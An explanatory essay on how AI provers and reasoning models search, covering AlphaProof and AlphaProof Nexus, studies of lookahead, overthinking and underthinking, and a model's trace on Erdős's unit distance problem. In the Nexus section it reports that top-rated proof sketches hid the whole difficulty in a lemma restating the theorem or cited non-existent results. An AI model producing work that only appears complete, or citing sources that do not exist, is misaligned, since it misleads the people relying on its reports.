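|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
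| With test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

More search clearly helped, but at a steep price: 360 times the computation added 10 to 12 percentage points.

Hubert and colleagues tested what the guidance contributed by running the search with copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The final copy solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier copies could not reach that level even with vastly more search. The search procedure was the same throughout, so the difference came from the network. This is good evidence that better guidance can raise the solve rate beyond what extra search achieved at any amount they tried. But the network learned that guidance from millions of earlier searches, so part of the trial and error took place during training instead of during the test.

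The effect of better guidance is harder to isolate for test-time training, which used at least 100 times as much computation as the longest plain search in the table. Between two minutes and 12 hours, each tenfold increase in plain search added a little over four points. If that trend had continued, plain search would have reached about 52% on the Olympiad problems and 48% on the Putnam problems at 50 TPU days. Test-time training reached 53.9% and 45.5%. At 500 TPU days, it was two or three points above the trend on both sets. Hubert and colleagues say that the method often solves problems that are intractable for tree search alone, and plain search may well level off before 50 TPU days. But without a plain search run that used as much computation, the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better guidance.

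AlphaProof's results by subject suggest a limit to how much extra computation helps. Between the smallest and largest amounts of computation, a 360,000-fold increase, the share of Olympiad number theory problems it solved rose from 38.6% to 75.7%, but the share of combinatorics problems rose only from 11.2% to 20.3%. Weak guidance may be one reason. Another may be that combinatorics problems are awkward to state in Lean. Experts failed to formalise one of the 2024 combinatorics problems on their first day of trying.

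AlphaProof was well ahead of earlier tree-search provers. HyperTree Proof Search, which handles split goals similarly, had solved 41.0% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. AlphaProof solved 96.3% using two TPU minutes per problem, although on a corrected version of the set. Its lead over provers without tree search was smaller on this benchmark. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has a language model write Lean proofs mixed with ordinary explanation, had reached 88.9%.

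### AlphaProof Nexus

By May 2026 Google DeepMind had built AlphaProof Nexus, in which a more general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses AlphaProof as a tool. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which works on proof sketches. A sketch is a Lean file with gaps, each marked by a placeholder that Lean accepts provisionally. Gemini reasons about the problem in prose, edits the sketch and reads Lean's error messages. It can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which typically gets 400 simulations to prove or disprove it.

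One example comes from Erdős problem 125, which concerns how densely the sums of two sets of whole numbers fill the number line. AlphaProof closed all but one of the gaps in the proof sketch. Gemini judged the remaining goal too large, broke it into smaller lemmas and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved them all. A disproof is just as useful, because it shows that the sketch relies on something false. The system stores these results so that the work isn't repeated for other sketches.

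In the full version, ten copies of Gemini share a collection of sketches, and a selection rule picks which one to develop next. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks the sketches in groups of seven, because Lean can only check whether a proof is complete and can't estimate the value of an unfinished one. The program turns these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and keeps the 64 highest-rated sketches. It scores each by its rating plus a bonus that is larger for sketches selected less often, much like AlphaZero's but without the policy term. Unlike AlphaProof's value estimates, which apply to positions within a proof, these ratings apply to whole strategies.

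Sketches could receive high ratings even when the hard part of the proof remained undone. When Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the top-rated sketches for a sample of unsolved problems, many left the entire difficulty in a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. The rating model's instructions included an explicit warning against leaving out a proof's central insight, but sketches that did so still came out on top.

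The full system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, at a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. The team considered only Erdős problems that someone had already written in formal logic, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions on the nine problems that the full system had solved. The most basic version ran independent copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each editing its own sketch using Lean's error messages. It solved all nine problems without AlphaProof, ratings or a shared collection.

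The additional machinery saved money on two hard problems, 125 and 138, where the full system cost between a fifth and a half as much as the versions without shared sketches. On the others it was only about half as cost-efficient. Giving the basic version access to AlphaProof made little difference on four of the six problems in the main comparison and helped on the other two. The selection rule did not help by itself. With only one copy of Gemini drawing sketches from the rated collection, the full system did worse than the basic version, which continued from its latest sketch.

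On these problems, the quality of the model proposing the steps mattered more than the method for choosing among them. Two smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine within a 24-hour limit, even with 100 attempts each per problem. AlphaProof's tree search alone also solved none, using about 64 TPU hours per problem.

The number of attempts still mattered for the strong model. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic version 100 times on each problem, and grouping those runs raised the chance of success, with diminishing returns. The test favoured the full system because it used only nine problems which that system had already solved, so it could not reveal problems that only a simpler version would solve. It also put AlphaProof at a disadvantage by running it without test-time training, the procedure behind its Olympiad solutions.

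Other groups have built provers around general language models that call Lean as a tool. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents of a newer system, AlphaProof Code, had written more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

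Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained provers to simple loops around general models, and expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink as those models improve. In their basic version, Gemini chooses what to try and when to give up as it writes, without an outside program to rank the possible strategies.

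## Searching within one stream of written reasoning

In single-stream reasoning, the model's only record of its search is the text it has written so far. To choose each new token, it processes all of that text, computes a probability for every possible token and draws one according to those probabilities.

In the number puzzle, where the aim is to get from 2 to 14 by doubling or adding 3, a model might write that adding 3 gives 5, that doubling 5 gives 10, and that 10 leads only to 20 or 13. It might then write that this path fails and go back to 2, which only requires referring to an earlier line. From there it could double 2 to get 4, add 3 to get 7, and double 7 to get 14.

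Unlike AlphaProof, a single stream of written reasoning has no selection rule that sends it back to neglected branches. If the model writes that 4 leads to 8 or 7 and then follows only 8, the 7 stays in the text, but no rule makes the model return to it.

Whether the model gives up on an approach depends on the next few words it generates. At the end of a paragraph that has gone badly, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to words that continue the calculation and 0.3 to "alternatively". That one distribution fills the roles of both the policy and the value estimate in AlphaProof.

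The text is also an imperfect memory, because the model can fail to find the right line in it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a test in which R1 had to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems and then restate the fact. In the trials where R1 stated a fact at the start, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time.

### What a reward for the answer can teach

A reward for correct answers can be enough to teach some pruning. Suppose a model often reaches a certain kind of impasse. If it carries on, it gets the right answer 10% of the time, and if it switches approach, 40% of the time. At first it does both equally often. Out of 100 attempts, 5 succeed after carrying on and 20 after switching, so 80% of the correct attempts contain the switch. Reinforcing the correct attempts makes switching more likely at similar impasses, although nobody has labelled the first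 approach a dead end.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReJump* that training changed how two small models searched. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers to make 24, and its successive attempts became less similar. A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that usually have only one or two workable routes, and its attempts became more similar and more often correct.

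The reward doesn't show where an attempt went wrong or whether an abandoned approach would have worked, and it doesn't penalize detours. The model also learns the least from the hardest problems, where good pruning would save the most work, because all its attempts at them may fail.

Many models also learn from worked solutions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) points out that these usually contain only one or a few successful paths, without the reason for choosing them over the alternatives. A model that imitates these solutions may learn to rely on an irrelevant feature of the problem instead.

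### Many attempts, little lookahead

Zeng and colleagues used another language model to convert traces into trees of partial solutions, recording the order in which the reasoning model visited them. On the Game of 24, they compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, with the ordinary models they were trained from. Both groups got about the same share of their attempted solutions right. The reasoning models solved more problems because they wrote out more attempts, and more varied ones, before answering. They were also more likely to repeat an earlier attempt.

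The Game of 24 suits this kind of search because a model can check each attempt with a little arithmetic. In a proof, the value of a step may become clear only much later, so it matters how far ahead a model looks.

The most detailed measurement of lookahead comes from a board game. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, where players can place a piece in any empty square. They analysed 9,696 traces from only 14 of the models, because the others, including the leading commercial models, returned only summaries of their reasoning. They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree of every move the playing model had explicitly considered.

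In the deepest line of each trace, the models looked an average of only 1.78 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. In earlier research, human players looked between 4 and 6 moves ahead. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but after controlling for the number of first moves, Chen and colleagues detected no effect from looking further ahead.

They then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree using two formulas. The first passed values back from the deepest positions, as a chess program does. The second scored only the position directly after each candidate move, and it predicted better for every model they tested. Only the second formula was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns for only the first.

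Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' traces and let each model choose again. Removing the paragraphs about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns, so the written reasoning affected the move. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed on no more than 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made little difference.

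This is good evidence that the models made little use of the lookahead they wrote, but they may have used it more than the result suggests. A paragraph about the immediate move can contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead, so restoring that paragraph would also restore the verdict. The comparison with people is even rougher, because researchers inferred the human depths by fitting a model to people's moves, while Chen and colleagues took the models' depths directly from their traces.

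Ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model can't represent them reliably, as Chen and colleagues suggest. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from noughts and crosses in which a model chose the best move despite writing that the board had two noughts and one empty square, when it had one nought and six empty squares.

### How one misreading can close a branch

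Short lookahead is a serious handicap when the right first step looks no better than the wrong ones until many steps later. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) built proof-planning problems of this kind. Each consists of a starting fact, a goal and a list of facts such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal". The model has to name the next step of the proof. The difficulty depends on how many first steps are available and how many rounds of exhaustive search it takes to tell which one is right.

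The reasoning models did well on short problems, but when finding the right step took somewhere between 16 and 32 rounds, their accuracy fell to chance, about a half with two options and a quarter with four. Half the proofs in NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs, are about 16 lines or longer. The comparison is loose, because real mathematics gives a prover far more guidance than an arbitrary list of facts does.

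In a parallel version of the task, the model had to find a path through a network, given as a list of numbered points and the connections between them. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 traces in which R1 had wrongly concluded that a large network contained no path. R1 had overlooked a connection partway along a route in 15 of them and at the starting point in the other 5. Its reasoning after that mistake was consistent.

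In these cases, R1 misread the list, concluded that the connection was missing, and discarded the branch that contained the solution. Its reasoning resembles sound pruning, because the branch would have been a dead end if the connection really had been missing. The length limit did not cause these errors, since the reasoning models rarely reached it and tended to write less as the networks grew.

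These were 2025 models working without tools, and a short conventional program could solve every network in the set. But the same kind of mistake is possible whenever a model must track its options by rereading a long text.

### Going back over old ground

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reproduces a trace in which R1 worked out how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together, and rotations count as the same seating. R1 began by treating the three as a block. The block and the other five people can sit round the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, so the correct answer is 120 × 6 = 720.

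R1 then tried fixing Pierre's seat and got 240, which is the number of seatings with Pierre between the other two. Adding the seatings with Pierre at either end of the group would have brought the total back to 720. Instead, R1 went back and forth between 720 and 240. On its thirteenth pass it fixed a seat and got 240 again, and on its twentieth it got a third answer, 480.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls this repeated return to the same ideas "rumination". In 400 traces across four kinds of task, R1 typically made one long pass to a provisional answer and then a series of mostly shorter passes to reconsider it. In these later passes, it followed some new approaches to the end, dropped others almost at once, and often repeated checks it had already made. On harder mathematics problems, its traces repeated more of their own wording.

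The study also compared 50 traces for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. On many problems, accuracy rose with the length of the trace up to a point and then fell. The difficulty of the problem can't explain the fall, because the study compared traces on the same problem. But the extra length may not have caused it either, because a trace that goes wrong early is also likely to be long. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that this rise and fall is common among reasoning models.

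Researchers call excess reasoning overthinking, and it is easiest to see on simple problems. R1 used an average of 1,388 tokens on grade-school word problems, and *Thoughtology* reports that nearly half of these could be cut with little loss of accuracy.

### The chance of success along a trace

Whether a passage of reasoning looks repetitive or productive may not show whether it helps the model. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this by cutting a trace at some point, having the model continue from there 128 times, and counting how many continuations reached the right answer. They call the share of correct continuations the potential. It plays the same role as AlphaProof's value estimate, but researchers obtain it by trial and have to know the answer in advance.

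On AIME problems, the potential moved erratically even in traces that reached the correct answer. In one trace from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training, the potential fell during a detour and recovered when the model identified the problem's symmetry in *x* and *y*. It rose again when the model found the root of a cubic equation, then jumped at a routine calculation for no obvious reason.

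Bachmann and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B's potential rose sharply at some point in 36% of its correct traces and fell sharply in 18%, while 36% showed fairly steady progress. For Qwen3-0.6B, 41% of the correct traces contained a sharp fall and 15% showed steady progress. Both models could therefore follow a bad idea for a while and still reach a correct answer.

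Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential, averaged over correct traces, never falls from one step to the next. But a rise isn't evidence of good judgement, because selecting the correct traces would produce one even if the model chose its direction at random. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next paragraph takes it to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The average over all traces is still 0.5, but a correct trace is four times as likely to have gone through 0.8 as through 0.2, so the average over correct traces is 0.68.

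The sharp rises are more informative because they suggest that much of a problem's difficulty lies in a few steps. Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace, and as little as the first 20% let a weaker model solve problems it could not solve before.

### Brute force where an insight would do

Brainteasers often have both a slow solution by trial and a quick one that depends on an insight. For *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected 242 mathematical puzzles and 236 logic puzzles to see which kind of solution models tend to use.

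In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. The clues imply that their amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3 worked out the ratio and then checked the possible amounts one after another.

When Han and colleagues told o3 to avoid brute force, it wrote Sue's amount as a first digit *d* followed by a remainder *R*. For a six-digit amount, the two conditions then give 65*R* = 499,993*d*. Since 65 is 5 × 13, and 499,993 is a multiple of 13 but not of 5, *d* has to be 5. Then *R* is 38,461, so Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. The same reasoning rules out shorter numbers.

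When told simply to reason step by step, o3 used brute force on 13% of the mathematical puzzles and R1 on 20%. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from which R1 was trained, used it on 41%. When told to reason rigorously and avoid brute force, o3 used it on 6%, and its accuracy stayed at about 80%. This suggests that o3 could often have found an insight instead of using brute force but had no strong tendency to do so, as one would expect from training that rewards only the answer.

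Another possible explanation is that the instruction changed how o3 presented its work more than how it searched. Han and colleagues used o3 itself to judge which solutions relied on brute force, and because OpenAI hides o3's traces, the judge had only the finished solutions.

### Leaving too early and staying too long

A model can fail by abandoning a good approach or by persisting with a bad one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, named the first failure underthinking. They studied two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and divided their reasoning traces into "thoughts", each of which follows one approach. On the 2024 AIME, traces that ended in a wrong answer switched approach about five times as often as those that ended in a correct one, and were more than three times as long. In one example, the first of 25 thoughts was on the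 right track after 411 tokens, but the model wrote another 7,270 tokens and then guessed.

Hard problems cause both more switching and more wrong answers, so these figures don't show that switching causes the errors. To test that, Wang and colleagues gave two other models each thought and the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. In more than 70% of the wrong responses, the models judged that at least one thought could.

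That figure is probably too high. In a trial, the method wrongly passed about 18% of the incorrect thoughts. If those errors were independent, a response with ten worthless thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that passed. The errors cast less doubt on the finding that promising thoughts were more common near the start of a trace. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that, in small models trained on R1's output, premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

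More recent work has found many cases of the opposite failure. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined failed attempts by open-weight models at interactive visual puzzles and traced each failure to a wrong belief formed in the first few steps. The models questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. Some found a correct alternative and then went back to the original belief. Because the study examined only failed attempts, these figures exclude attempts in which a model corrected itself and succeeded.

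*How Language Models Fail* (2026) found signs of early commitment across five model families. In many of its tests, the first part of a trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did, as if the model had already taken the wrong path and the rest added little information.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) compares the two patterns on problems beyond a model's ability. Between 57% and 68% of the failures were coherent-looking arguments with a subtle error. In another 30% to 40%, the model kept proposing new attempts without recognising that it was making no progress. The rest were loops that repeated the same steps, and these became rarer as the problems got harder.

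Both failures can occur in the same trace. In the seating problem, R1 moved away from the correct count of 720 and kept returning to the incorrect 240.

They are also much easier to recognise with hindsight. Wang and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, and *TopoBench* (2026), a set of hard spatial puzzles, defines premature commitment partly by whether a model's early moves differ from the correct solution. The model has neither when it has to choose. An approach that would have worked may have looked poor given the information the model had then, so dropping it could have been reasonable.

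### Attempts to correct the balance

The simplest correction changes how the model picks its words and needs no training. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, dividing their odds by about 20. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. For the stronger DeepSeek-R1, the penalty cut switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, so most of the switches it removed had apparently made little difference. Telling R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

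A penalty like this discourages good switches as much as bad ones. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to tell them apart. They found where a model changed direction from its wording and from sudden increases in its uncertainty about the next token. They then gave the model the question and the abandoned thought, and made it continue that thought without switching. If it reached the right answer, they trained it to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written.

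Making the original model continue an abandoned thought to an answer is a stricter test of that thought than asking another model to judge it. Peng and colleagues trained four models on mathematics alone and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems.

| Model | Tokens, all four tests | Accuracy, all four tests | Accuracy, programming only |
|---|---|---|---|
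| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −30.0% | +1.9 points | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5% | +4.0 points | +11.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −19.3% | +2.3 points | +4.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4% | +2.9 points | +3.3 points |

The gains in programming suggest that the models learned something that applies to more than one kind of problem. But Peng and colleagues discarded every example in which the forced continuation failed, so the training contained no cases where switching was the right decision, and the models had to infer when to switch. All four models are also far smaller than those behind this year's research proofs.

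Less switching isn't always better. On the Game of 24, Zeng and colleagues generated three responses to each problem and picked the one whose successive attempts were least similar. QwQ-32B reached 82% accuracy this way, compared with 76% when they took the most common answer. A model that had learned to commit early to one approach would probably do worse on a task like this.

Another approach is to give correct answers a larger reward when the trace is short. Wang and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Arora and Zanette, which aims to reduce the computation used for reasoning while preserving accuracy. This reward discourages detours, but also the long attempts that hard problems may require.

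Rewarding progress would give the model feedback before it finishes reasoning. Bachmann and colleagues built traces of the kind such feedback might favour, generating several candidates for each passage and keeping the one with the highest potential. These traces advanced much more steadily than ordinary ones. Since the method depends on knowing the answer, it could supply training material but couldn't guide a search for an unknown proof.

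*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes deleting part of a model's written reasoning when the model is stuck on a bad approach. In one geometry problem, a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle, then tried to justify the assumption in its later reasoning. The method deletes everything from the mistake onward and prompts the model to continue from there. The model can then take a different branch because the false assumption is no longer in the text.

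## What one model tried and dropped on the unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946. For five points, the maximum is seven pairs. Nobody knows the exact maximum for large *n*, so mathematicians study how fast it grows.

A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with spacing 1 has about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* illustrates this with small numbers. If the spacing is 1/5, a point has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². If the spacing is 1/√65, it has 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

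These sums of squares come from factorising in the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which match the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Each further prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 adds a pair of factors and doubles the number of directions in which a point has neighbours. The first four such primes, 5, 13, 17 and 29, multiply to 32,045 and give 64 directions. Including the next, 37, would double that to 128, but the grid would need 37 times as many points to fit the longer steps equally well.

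Because the primes keep getting larger, the gain slows down. Erdős's grid has about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*, and since log log *n* grows without limit, the exponent falls towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement improves on this formula except in the constant. Sawin (2026) points out in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that Erdős sometimes made a weaker conjecture, that for any fixed δ above zero the maximum eventually falls below *n*^(1 + δ). The model worked on the stronger conjecture, but its proof refutes both by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Sawin then proved that δ can be slightly more than 0.014.

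### Constructions that a calculation ruled out

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the model's trace, runs to more than 60 pages. In the first few, the model tries a series of constructions, all starting from a collection of unit steps, and compares each with the grid. A set of points has many unit distances if many different steps lead from one point of the set to another. But unrelated steps keep leading to new points, which makes the set too large, so the steps need to combine in many ways.

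The simplest construction takes *d* unit steps in unrelated directions and includes every point reachable using each step at most once. These points form a flattened hypercube. There are 2ᵈ of them, each with *d* neighbours, which gives about ½ *n* log₂ *n* pairs at unit distance. With 20 steps there are about a million points with 20 neighbours each, whereas a point well inside a million-point grid can have 64. The gap widens as *n* grows, and the model drops the idea.

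It then tries roots of unity, the unit steps that point from the center of a regular polygon to its corners. Some of these steps are combinations of others. For example, all 30 steps of a regular 30-sided polygon are sums and differences of just eight of them. But this reduction grows extremely slowly, roughly like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of sides, so the construction barely improves on the hypercube.

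The next candidate is the number (3 + 4i)/5. It and all its powers have length 1, and the powers point in infinitely many directions. The first *m* powers fit on a grid with spacing 1/5ᵐ, but such a grid has only 4(2*m* + 1) unit steps: 12 at spacing 1/5, 20 at 1/25 and 28 at 1/125. Each additional power adds eight directions but needs 25 times as many points. The model also identifies this as a special case of Erdős's construction.

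These calculations justify pruning only the exact construction they test, and may not apply to a small variation of it. For instance, the fraction (3 + 4i)/5 equals (2 + i)/(2 − i), and the final proof uses fractions of this form in larger number systems.

The model also repeats itself. It works out the hypercube's count four times in the first 25 pages, with the same result each time.

### Theorems, analogies and missing arguments

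The model also considered transferring a dense pattern from arithmetic modulo a prime *q* to the ordinary plane. In that arithmetic, a plane has *n* = *q*² points, and each has about *q* neighbours at "distance" 1, so the number of such pairs grows like *n*^(3/2). The equations transfer to the complex numbers, but squares can be negative there. For example, *x* = 2 and *y* = √3·i satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 1, although no real point one unit from the origin has *x* = 2. Such dense patterns cannot exist in the ordinary plane, because *n* points there have at most a constant times *n*^(4/3) unit distances, by a 1984 theorem of Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter. The model dropped the idea on page 6, considered it again on page 34 and called it a "mirage" on page 59.

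The model also tried to prove the conjecture, beginning with known incidence bounds, which limit how often points can lie on given curves. All the points one unit from a given point lie on a circle, and two such circles meet in at most two places, so at most two points are one unit from both centres. That alone limits the number of unit-distance pairs to about *n*^(3/2), and the 1984 theorem lowers the limit to *n*^(4/3). Both results are far from the conjecture. To get closer, a proof would have to make more use of the circles being the same size, and the model could not name a theorem that does this.

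The model also considered a proof based on rigidity, treating the points as joints and the unit distances as bars. A framework with *n* joints generally becomes rigid at 2*n* − 3 bars, and beyond that the bar lengths can't be chosen freely, so a framework with far more bars, all of length 1, might be impossible. But the triangular lattice has about 3*n* unit bars, so counting bars is not enough. A proof would have to classify the special coincidences that allow extra bars, and the model wrote that it did not see how to get "a clean bound" this way.

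The model relied heavily on an analogy when it dropped elliptic curves, a type of curve whose points can be combined to produce new ones. A set of points built from only four basic steps can contain infinitely many unit steps, which correspond to points with fractional coordinates on such a curve. To use many of these steps at once, the model would have to put the fractions over a common denominator. It judged that this denominator would grow large enough to cancel the gain, as happens with fractions on a circle. This is plausible, but the model did not prove it for every curve it might have used.

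The four reasons for dropping an idea differ in strength. The hypercube calculation and the 1984 theorem each rule out something definite. The analogy with the circle gives a reason to expect failure. "I do not see how" mainly describes what the model can do at the time, and it is usually why the model stops trying to prove the conjecture.

### A detour that nearly worked

The model has observed that any finite arrangement can be replaced by one whose coordinates are algebraic, meaning they solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. But the equations may be enormously complicated, which makes the fact useless for a proof. On page 6, the model considers whether that complexity could produce counterexamples, and writes, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

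A number field consists of the fractions, one or more algebraic numbers, and everything that ordinary arithmetic produces from them. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify each member. The numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are fractions, form a field of degree 2. Replacing √2 with −√2 throughout keeps all the arithmetic valid, so each number has two versions, which mathematicians call embeddings. In a field of degree *d*, each number has *d* versions.

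Number fields provide a way to build a grid in many dimensions and flatten it into the plane. Every number field has its own counterpart of the whole numbers, and each of these integers has several versions, one for each way of placing the field inside the complex numbers. The construction takes the integers whose versions are all below a certain size and plots one version of each as a point in the plane. The other versions act as hidden coordinates, and limiting their size keeps the set finite. A unit step must have length 1 in the plotted version and must also be small in the hidden ones, or it will lead out of the set.

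From page 13 on, the model spends much of its effort on fields in which only one pair of versions is complex and the rest are real. These fields contain many units (whole numbers whose reciprocals are also whole) that have length exactly 1 in the plotted version. A rough count of these units predicts far more pairs of points at distance 1 than Erdős's conjecture allows, and on page 24 the model writes, "This seems too easy. Where is the catch?"

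The model checks that different numbers give different points, that the steps have length 1, and that the prediction doesn't violate the 1984 theorem. It finds no mistakes. The weak point is the size of the units in the hidden versions. The model can estimate how densely they are packed on average, but they might be crowded along a few directions, with too few in the range the construction needs. A highly symmetric field would spread them more evenly, but in such a field the versions are either all real or all complex. The model therefore has neither an example that works nor a proof that none exists, and around page 35 it drops the approach, leaving a conditional result.

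While working on these fields, the model noted that in Erdős's grid the loss from larger denominators exactly cancels the gain from more directions. It treated this as evidence that "any real construction must pay a similar cost somewhere". The final construction does have such losses, but they don't cancel the gain.

### The branch that came back

The successful branch uses CM fields. A CM field is built from a field whose versions are all real, such as the numbers *a* + *b*√2, by adding the square root of something that is negative in every version, such as −1. Every version of the new field is complex, and complex conjugation, which swaps i and −i, works the same way in all of them, so a number that has length 1 in one version has length 1 in every version. This solves the problem left unresolved in the long detour, where a unit step in the plane could become large in the hidden coordinates.

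The model considers CM fields on page 3 and rejects them. At that point it is looking for units of length 1, and the only ones in a CM field are roots of unity, which it has already found too weak. In the Gaussian integers, for example, these are 1, −1, i and −i. The model repeats the argument on page 23 and concludes, "No good." The argument is correct but covers only algebraic integers. Dividing any nonzero element of a CM field by its conjugate also gives a number of length 1 under every complex embedding, and that number need not be an algebraic integer.

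By pages 7 and 8 the model is using such fractions, and it considers the case where one fixed prime splits into as many factors as the field's degree allows. For the prime 2, the estimate is nearly *n*² pairs, more than the 1984 theorem allows. The model concludes that the estimate must leave out something that lowers the count, possibly the size of the factors, which might be enormous in some versions. On page 28 it returns to the idea, calling it "a dangerous thought". This time it allows for huge factors and estimates fewer pairs than Erdős's grid gives.

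On page 39 the model finally distinguishes the size of a factor from the size of the step. If the factor is α and its conjugate is ᾱ, the step is α/ᾱ. Its length is 1 in every version, however large α is, so size no longer counts against the idea as it did on pages 8 and 28. Only the denominators still count against it.

In the next important passage, which begins "Suppose optimistically that", the model assumes that there are CM fields of ever higher degree in which a fixed prime *p* splits completely, and that all the factors are actual numbers in the field. This gives an idealised estimate of about *n*^(1 + log 2/log *p*) pairs. For *p* = 5 the exponent is 1.43, which is still above the limit of 4/3, but for *p* = 13 it is 1.27, which the theorem permits. The contradiction on page 8 had therefore excluded the strongest form of the construction, but a weaker form was enough to refute Erdős's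 conjecture.

### Raising the degree instead of adding points

Erdős took larger and larger sets of points from the Gaussian integers, which belong to a single number field. The new construction instead raises the degree of the field while keeping the same bound on the size of the points. The number of points still grows because a bounded region of a higher-dimensional space can hold more of them.

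The change helps because a single prime can supply many choices. In the Gaussian integers, 13 splits into one pair of factors, giving one choice between two. In a CM field with *d* pairs of versions, a prime that splits completely gives *d* pairs of factors and so *d* choices. To get 20 choices, Erdős's grid needs 20 different primes, and the product of the smallest suitable ones is about 2 × 10³⁶. If 13 splits completely in a CM field with 20 pairs of versions, it gives 20 choices, and the corresponding product is 13²⁰, or about 2 × 10²². Each further choice multiplies this product by 13, while in the grid it multiplies the product by a larger prime each time.

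If the number of points is at most *B*ᵈ and each has on average about *D*ᵈ neighbours, for fixed *B* and *D* greater than 1, then the average number of neighbours is at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, as a disproof requires. Other losses can be absorbed if they multiply by a constant each time *d* goes up by 1, but a loss that grows like *d*ᵈ would destroy the gain.

One drawback comes from the optimistic assumption. In most number fields, whole numbers don't factor uniquely. Mathematicians restore unique factorisation by working with ideals, which behave like factors but need not correspond to any single number. Ideals fall into classes, and two ideals in the same class differ only by multiplication by an actual number. On page 41 the model considers using these numbers as steps, but concludes that only ideals corresponding to actual numbers will do, because the steps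 need not have length 1. By page 49 it has fixed this by dividing each of these numbers by its conjugate.

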